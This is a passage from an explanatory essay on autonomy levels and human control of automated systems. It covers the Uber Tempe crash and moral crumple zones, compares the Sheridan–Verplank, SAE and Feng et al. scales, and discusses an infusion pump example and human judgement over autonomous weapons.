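The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a more mixed case. The operator had been looking down at a television show, so she deserved some of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, although the company's decisions had made her override less likely to succeed.

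An override creates the clearest risk of a moral crumple zone, because the supervisor is nominally responsible for catching every failure. One test is whether an attentive person with ordinary skills would have had enough time and information to prevent the harm. If not, the company should not be able to shift responsibility to someone by putting them in the driver's seat.

When nobody can intervene, blame may instead fall on a remote assistant or the person who signed the safety case. Baum and colleagues propose separating the duty to answer for harm from blame for it. Whoever deploys an agent would owe an explanation for harm within their area of responsibility, even if they could not have foreseen it, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The deployer could be blamed only if they could neither justify nor excuse what happened. The system's maker could also be fully answerable,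 since one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

This would make it harder for everyone involved to blame the machine. But it could be unfair to an employee who had to sign the approval or lose their job, because a person who could not have refused permission did not control the system by granting it.

### What do other scales measure?

Other scales use similar language but grade different things. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does all the planning. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person stops it within a set time. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports to the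 person. At level 10, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe only how closely a person is involved, and "out of the loop" means that a person neither takes part nor watches. SAE's scale describes who does the driving. At level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. The system controls steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, while the driver supervises. A person must still be ready to take over if the system can't continue at level 3, but not at level 4. Only at level 5 can the system drive wherever a human driver reasonably could.

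*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent could still ask its user to approve every action.

The table places the same robotaxi on each scale. The car drives itself within a city with nobody watching it continuously, requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may cross at a dark traffic light, and can pull over by itself.

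| Scale | What it grades | Position of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what the computer reports | About 5 at the dark light; about 8 when it brakes, if staff can look up the reason later |
| In, on or out of the loop | Whether a person takes part or watches | In the loop at the dark light; mostly out of it otherwise |
| SAE | Who drives and who handles the fallback | 4 throughout |
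| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Passenger: observer; assistant: approver at the dark light |
| McDermid | How people can prevent harm | Operational control at the dark light; minimal risk state after a serious fault |

Each position is reasonable, but none shows whether the car is safe. The car would stay at SAE level 4 whether its remote assistants answered in two seconds or ten minutes. It would also get the same result on Sheridan and Verplank's scale with or without an independent emergency brake.

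### Are levels useful at all?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, objected in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that levels of autonomy direct attention to the computer rather than to how people and computers work together. The board also pointed out that a system performs several functions at once. A person may make the decisions for some while the computer handles others, so a single level cannot describe the whole system. In a later presentation, the board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

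*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) reports that the board defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Under the board's alternative framework, designers should state which functions fall to people and which to the computer, and make the trade-offs visible. The division can change during a mission and can differ between, say, a drone's operator and the commander.

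Another problem with a single scale is that more automation does not always mean less human control. The Air Force's Auto GCAS adds automation but leaves an alert pilot in control until a crash is imminent. Manheim and Homewood attribute several weaknesses of levels to the idea of a single loop that people are either inside or outside. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

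These criticisms apply most strongly when one label describes a whole system. A level can still be useful if it refers to one function in one situation. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) tells software engineers to ask what level a task deserves and what verification would justify that level. McDermid's scheme also works best when applied this way, because each of his levels needs different evidence.

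A hospital infusion pump shows how several levels can operate together. Suppose it delivers a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure.

| Situation | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse sets the dose, and nothing flows until the nurse confirms it | Operational control | Nurses notice wrong doses |
| The patient reacts badly, and the nurse stops the flow | Override | Nurses notice and respond in time |
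| Air enters the tube, and the pump stops automatically | Automated off switch | The sensor detects air reliably, and the alarm brings help |
| The mains power fails, and the pump continues on its battery until a nurse arrives | Minimal risk state | The battery lasts long enough, and the dose stays correct |

Stopping an infusion pump is the safer response to air in the tube, but it could be dangerous after a power cut, when the patient still needs the drug. A hospital that classified the whole pump as "human on the loop" might test how quickly nurses respond and forget to test the battery.

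### Weapons

Autonomous weapons are the hardest case, because they are meant to harm people or destroy things and a mistaken attack may be irreversible. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require a person to approve each target. The weapons must keep to a time and area consistent with what their commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't, it must end the attack or seek further human input.

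These rules resemble the last two of McDermid's levels in that both involve permission beforehand, a defined operating domain and an automatic stop. A supporter could argue that "appropriate" has to be flexible, since a system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act. Critics can reply that the word sets no minimum, so the department decides for itself how much judgement is enough.

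Some critics, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on what human control requires in "specific attacks" (SIPRI 2020). That focus would be hard to reconcile with general permission for a campaign. *Meaningful human command* (2023) notes that the Red Cross also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select human targets and apply force to them.

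But requiring approval for each attack does not guarantee good judgement. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* warn that stress and time pressure can easily disrupt careful reasoning. A commander planning an operation the day before may think more clearly than an operator with ten seconds to decide. *Meaningful human command* explores this possibility by treating directives that people write before deployment as a form of command.

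But the commander has to understand a lot in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon that includes the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubt that official procedures alone will ensure that commanders can assess all this.

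Even a well-informed commander can't foresee everything. Suppose a commander permits a weapon to attack military vehicles in an empty valley for six hours, and a column of refugees arrives in the fourth hour. If nobody can intervene, the refugees' safety depends on whether the weapon recognises them. Limiting the permission to 20 minutes, while someone watches the roads into the valley, would make their safety depend much less on the weapon.
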